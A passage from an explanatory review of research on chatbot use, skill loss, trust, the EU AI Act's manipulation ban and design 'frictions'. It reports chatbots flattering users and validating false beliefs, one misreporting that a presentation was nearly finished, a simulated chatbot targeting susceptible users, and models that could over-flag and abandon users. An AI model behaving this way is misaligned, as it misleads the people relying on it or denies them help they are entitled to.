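All of these studies concern people who were learning or practising, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. There is very little direct evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study at several medical centres, in which Budzyń and colleagues warned that doctors who perform colonoscopies might lose skill after working with AI. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could have affected the results. The AI was image-analysis software, and doctors may respond differently to a chatbot.

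Other work is relevant to the question but doesn't answer it. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent AI users showed weaker critical thinking, but surveys can't show whether the AI use came first. They also describe a study of consultants without technical training, who did data science tasks better with AI but lost the advantage once they had to work without it. They gained no lasting skill, but didn't lose any either. Bastani and colleagues mention that America's aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they would keep their flying skills. That advice was a precaution, and it concerned a skill that chatbots don't replace.

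The largest study of experienced people, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among users with no link to the teams for two elite competitions, but not among users linked to those teams. Among some newer programmers who reached the elite university competition, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern associated with AI use performed better without AI.

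One explanation is that people who use AI to practise more effectively qualify for contests held without it, while those who let it do their practice for them don't. But the data show only an association. Slower improvement also doesn't mean lost skill, since a programmer can improve more slowly than others and still be better than a year ago.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell from existing data how AI affects people's skills over time. Controlled studies can measure learning, but they involve few people. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they can do without it. A company can easily see that its programmers finish more work with AI, but to find out whether they have lost skill, it would have to test them regularly without AI and compare them with similar programmers who had used it less.

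### Trust over repeated conversations

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether people's attitudes to a chatbot change with repeated use. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had information about the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information and remembered nothing from one day to the next.

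Over the five days, people felt closer to all three versions of the chatbot and rated them as more competent and more useful. Each rating rose by about 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points in total, and personalization made no detectable difference to the increase. People also said they were more likely to take the chatbot's advice.

The version without personalization can't have become more competent by getting to know its users. People may have underrated it at first and corrected their view, or they may have come to trust it more simply because it was familiar. To find out which, researchers could use Jacovi and colleagues' test and vary the quality of the advice. The trial did test overreliance by having the AI suggest impossible uses for a household object. The personalized groups accepted no more of these suggestions than the others did. But people took this test only once,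 at the end, so it can't show whether they had become less careful.

By the end, people who used the memory version or the unpersonalized one were less comfortable asking other people for advice, including friends and experts. People whose chatbot had used the survey showed no such drop for friends and experts. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the changes could partly reflect five days of thinking about relationships or answering the same questions repeatedly.

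In a three-week study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people who repeatedly used sycophantic AI came to find human interaction more effortful and less satisfying. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, studied single conversations. The change was in how people felt about interacting with others, and it doesn't show that their judgment got worse.

People who ask AI for advice more often don't necessarily follow it more blindly. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when it came with a bad justification. Frequency of use can also rise for reasons unrelated to trust. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the last, but some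 people left and others joined between surveys, and AI use was growing everywhere.

### Daily users who feel more capable

Many regular users say AI has made them more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. One fixed a door after sending ChatGPT a photograph of it. Another, whose son is autistic, learned enough to judge whether clinicians knew their subject.

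These users kept using AI even after it failed them. One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. She kept getting messages that it was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting the chatbot failed to produce it. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot. A medical student also kept using AI after getting a false figure in some investment advice, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." For people like him, more frequent use of AI doesn't indicate greater trust.

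The benefits they describe may be real, and experiments that measure only unaided test scores would miss them. A parent who gets better care for a child has benefited even if they couldn't pass an exam on autism. But people can feel more capable when their abilities haven't improved. The study had no comparison group, and because it recruited daily users, it left out people who had tried AI and given it up. Several participants also worried about losing abilities. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head.

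### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues warn that small effects may build up over months or years of daily use, but their experiments can't show whether this happens. The six-point gap in their second experiment fits at least two explanations. People may get discouraged when they lose the assistant and recover by the next day, in which case the gap would be about the same after 100 sessions as after one. Or they may miss some practice in each session with AI, in which case they would fall further and further behind people who work alone. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, when both explanations predict the same result. Testing people again a week later would help distinguish the two explanations.

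People also adapt, so a student who fails an exam after relying on a chatbot may stop relying on it, while one who passes may rely on it more. Researchers cannot predict the effect of long exposure from a strong effect in one session. In the eight-week persuasion trial, for example, covert persuasion changed views far less than a single open conversation did. The review *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant relationship between how long students used AI and how much it affected their learning, but it compared different studies rather than following the same students for years.

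Longer trials have their own problems. Participants drop out, may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them, and may not resemble people who would refuse to take part (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, *Long-term Measurements*, 2026). Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying people who already use chatbots heavily, but then they can't easily tell what the chatbot caused. For example, if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both may be true (Li, Jiang and Liu, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, 2026).

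Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, for company, and so do a quarter of the others. Then 100 of the 300 heavy users are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 light users (14%). A survey would find heavy users more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though chatbots caused none of the loneliness. The same reasoning applies to students who use AI because they are struggling.

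In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and measured outcomes such as loneliness and time spent with others. In the updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Those people may have been worse off for other reasons, but the trial doesn't show that heavy use is harmless either, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign people to something that changes how much they use it, such as free or paid access, and then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who hardly used it.

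## Rules and designs meant to keep trust accurate

Nobody yet knows how years of chatbot use affect people's reasoning, but lawmakers and developers have already had to decide how chatbots may influence their users. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the ban in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

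### What the European ban requires

The ban applies to companies that sell or provide an AI system in the EU and to organizations that use one. A regulator would have to show four things, and a plausible causal link between them:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
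3. It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a man named Emil takes tablets for high blood pressure and suspects he doesn't need them. A chatbot praises him for listening to his body, tells him he has researched the subject better than most doctors, and agrees that he can stop taking the tablets. He stops taking them and has a stroke.

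The flattery might count as purposefully manipulative, though not as subliminal, since Emil could read every word. The Commission uses "purposefully manipulative" for techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn high ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is how a chatbot might learn to flatter. However, "merely incidental" manipulation is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions, so the regulator would need evidence of a learned pattern of flattery, not just one bad reply.

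The false medical claim might also count as deceptive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the guidelines as exempting hallucinations if the company has warned users about them. The Commission is more cautious, writing that hallucinations "may not" count as deceptive, particularly if the company has also built in safeguards and the system is not meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health. A small-print warning about possible mistakes might not be enough in Emil's case.

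The second and third conditions concern what Emil did. The Commission counts effects on people's beliefs as part of the impairment, but the ban requires a decision, so a false belief that Emil never acted on would not be enough. The influence must be substantial, though a regulator can act before anyone has been affected if such an effect is likely. Regulators normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the affected group. That would miss a chatbot that encouraged only its most susceptible users, as the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to do. The Commission therefore lets regulators consider the effect on particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to them.

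To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting their behaviour. Emil may not have known that chatbots tend to agree with their users. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. By that reasoning, a chatbot could have impaired Emil's decision even if everything it told him in favour of stopping was true.

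### The hardest element to show

A stroke is clearly significant harm, but the regulator would still have to link it to the flattery. The company could reply that Emil already doubted his tablets and would have stopped taking them anyway. Under the ban, the company is not responsible for harm caused by outside factors it could not reasonably foresee or control. Researchers can test whether flattery changes people's decisions by randomly assigning them to different chatbots, but they cannot ethically continue such an experiment until someone is seriously hurt.

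Psychological harm is even harder to prove. The Commission acknowledges that it can build up unnoticed and is difficult to measure. Someone like Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT encouraged to believe in a false discovery, might have a case, but it would depend on how badly the episode affected him and how much of that the chatbot caused. The passenger who accepts a false account of how wings work has no case, because the mistake does no significant harm.

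EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, argues in a discussion of advertising in ChatGPT that manipulation is difficult to define in the first place. For flattery, however, the Commission's example about human feedback gives regulators a starting point for a definition, but they have nothing similar to help them prove harm.

Most of the effects in the experiments on agreeable chatbots, such as greater certainty about a political opinion, would therefore be legal. So would a companion chatbot that seems human in order to keep people talking, as long as it doesn't cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it may be more useful against a chatbot that misleads customers into buying something.

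### Whether anyone has enforced it

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly penalized a chatbot company under the manipulation ban. The first test of the EU's AI rules came in October 2026 and concerned incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission gained powers over AI models in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block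 market access* (2026). These powers are separate from the national authorities' power to enforce the manipulation ban.

The ban may have had an effect despite the lack of cases. A company may have changed its chatbot to avoid a fine, but outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a change made for other reasons.

### What developers say their models should do

Developers' own rules can cover behaviour that is not harmful enough to be illegal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Anthropic wants Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, which is their ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced views where relevant and should not exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people. If Claude would be uncomfortable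 telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably rely on Claude for things they can't check, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but says their trust should respond to how reliable the source is. This is close to the definition of warranted trust. Anthropic also asks whether people would approve of their reliance if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently to someone who has said they want to improve.

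OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. The October 2026 version has five main values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and OpenAI treats people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value. This could create a conflict when a user asks for reassurance about a false theory, because faithfulness to the request might favour agreement while honesty requires the model to point out the error. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

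Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and in September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. DeepMind commits to testing for this capability and to strengthening its safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. A chatbot that misled many people about minor matters could remain below it. Google researchers El-Sayed and Brown (2024) had earlier taken a different approach, mapping the ways AI can persuade people and suggesting a safeguard for each.

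Some of these commitments are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with access to Claude or ChatGPT can suggest the same false belief in several ways and record how often the model corrects it. A narrow rule against flattery is easier to test this way than a broad value such as human agency, because people can disagree about what the value requires. Checking whether users would approve of their reliance on a model would require following them over time. To check DeepMind's threshold, outsiders would have to run persuasion experiments with people, and DeepMind would still decide whether the results amounted to severe harm.

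A written rule also does little if the company doesn't test whether its models follow it, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic.

### Questions that users must answer first

Another approach is to make users examine an answer before they accept it. One way to do this is with a cognitive forcing function, a step people must complete before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis can interrupt a hasty judgment. Earlier research found that such steps reduced overreliance on AI, but that people often disliked the most effective ones, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount.

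Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions with 214 people who reviewed AI-written work. In each of five tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app, the AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, completed the step assigned to their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback. They could earn a bonus for good feedback.

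One group had to identify an assumption at some point in the AI's plan. Another chose the most critical part of the plan and considered what would happen if that part failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance, which here meant accepting flawed work, was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered what might fail. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies it was at most about 19 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to add a question at all. The paper's abstract presents the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing overreliance, which is more than this result supports.

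A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the unadjusted figures. It indicates that looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with the control group, and it reverses the order of all four groups. It also suggests that people did better on tasks with errors, not worse. Perhaps the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback and the researchers described it as predicting accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question helped people considerably; otherwise, it made them worse at judging the work. Until this is resolved, the study can't support the claim that the question works better than nothing.

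People's preferences were also mixed. In the experiment, people rated the combined exercises as more helpful than either exercise alone, although the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried each exercise separately and had worked without either. Six preferred looking for assumptions, four preferred considering what might fail, and one preferred working without either exercise. One complained that considering failures "interrupted my thought process". These 12 people had agreed to spend an hour reviewing AI work for a study, so they may have been more patient than someone with a deadline.

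### Obstacles in every exchange

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six chatbots that added an obstacle to every exchange. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of the six chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one without AI. Afterwards they rated on a five-point scale how much each paragraph felt like their own, and later they tried to recall what they had written.

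| Obstacle | Increase in ownership rating, compared with ordinary chatbot | Significantly better recall |
|---|---|---|
| Users wrote at least 20 words and got a reply about half as long | +1.92 | Yes |
| Users drafted an answer before the chatbot replied | +1.04 | No |
| Users held down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 | Yes |
| Users could see the reply for only 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 | Yes |
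| The chatbot wrote one sentence per reply | +1.38 | Yes |
| The chatbot only asked questions | +2.25 | Yes |

The study didn't measure overreliance. The topics were matters of opinion, and the researchers didn't plant errors to see whether people would catch them. Better recall suggests that people paid more attention to what they wrote, but they can remember a false claim just as well as a true one. A stronger sense of ownership could also make people less willing to give up a mistake.

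All six obstacles made the task take longer, on average, than writing without AI, and all six increased frustration. People took about three minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and about six and a half with the one that required 20 words. One participant called writing 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off", and another got around the requirement by typing strings of repeated letters.

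The chatbot that only asked questions had the most promising results. People recalled 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot and 88% for writing alone. Some found that its questions helped them develop an argument. But one participant who had already decided what to argue wanted supporting information and found further questions frustrating. Many wanted to switch the obstacles on and off depending on the task.

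Hiding a reply also makes people put in effort, but much of it goes into getting the text back. One participant who kept losing sight of the reply was occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". The researchers suggest that obstacles work best when they make people put effort into understanding or constructing an answer.

The evidence is better for telling people whether an answer was correct. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the assistant's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and got feedback after each puzzle. But a chatbot can give this feedback only when someone already knows the correct answer, and people usually ask a chatbot because they don't know it.

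### The cost of a less agreeable chatbot

A company that makes its chatbot slower or more critical may lose users to one that doesn't. People in experiments tended to prefer chatbots that agreed with them. Users can notice agreement and speed immediately, but the benefit of avoiding a false belief may come much later, and people who never discover a mistake don't know that a more accurate chatbot would have helped them.

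Companies may profit from making a chatbot hard to leave. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), by the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, examines deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes chatbots that exploit people's emotions and desire for connection to keep them paying, sharing data and chatting.

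Optional settings reduce the commercial risk. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had a study mode that guides people through a problem instead of just giving the answer. But the people who most need such a setting may be the least likely to use it. Two of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed wanted questions turned off by default, partly because they already considered themselves critical of AI. They may have been right, but people can't always judge how critical they are. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, self-described experts in a subject were no better than others at resisting bad advice about it.

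A legal requirement would remove the advantage of being the most agreeable product if regulators could enforce it on every company. It would also impose the same design on people who don't need it, so legislators would want better evidence than the two design studies provide. Warnings are less of a burden on companies and users. Orchinik and Rand's warnings made people harder to persuade about politics, though a warning might also make people resist good arguments.

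### When protection becomes paternalism

Adults can reasonably object to a chatbot that withholds an answer for their own good. Someone who asks for a train time doesn't want to guess it first, and it is often rational to depend on a reliable source. Even on harder questions, people may have good reasons to spend their effort elsewhere. Forcing everyone to stop and think treats their time as less important than the chance of catching an error.

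The European guidelines show how difficult it is to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards quitting smoking. The Commission does not consider this prohibited, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Such a chatbot could still influence people in a way they can't examine. A friction design works openly, but it can still override what a person wants.

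The objection is weaker when a chatbot only refuses to confirm something false. The user has no right to the chatbot's agreement, and can ignore its opinion. The chatbot can also sympathize with a frightened person without agreeing that someone is following them.

Refusing to reassure people is risky because the chatbot may be wrong about who is mistaken. Suppose a developer instructs its model not to validate delusions, and one conversation in 1,000 contains one. If the model flags 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then out of 100,000 conversations it will flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. More than nine in ten of the people whose beliefs it questions will not be deluded.

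How much this matters depends on what the model does next. If it ends the conversation or urges the person to see a psychiatrist, it will insult or abandon about 1,000 people to help at most 90. If it explains its doubts and suggests a way to check the claim, a mistaken suspicion does the user little harm. In Emil's case, the chatbot could tell him that stopping his tablets suddenly may be dangerous and help him prepare questions for his doctor. If he was right about the tablets, he could then come off them safely.
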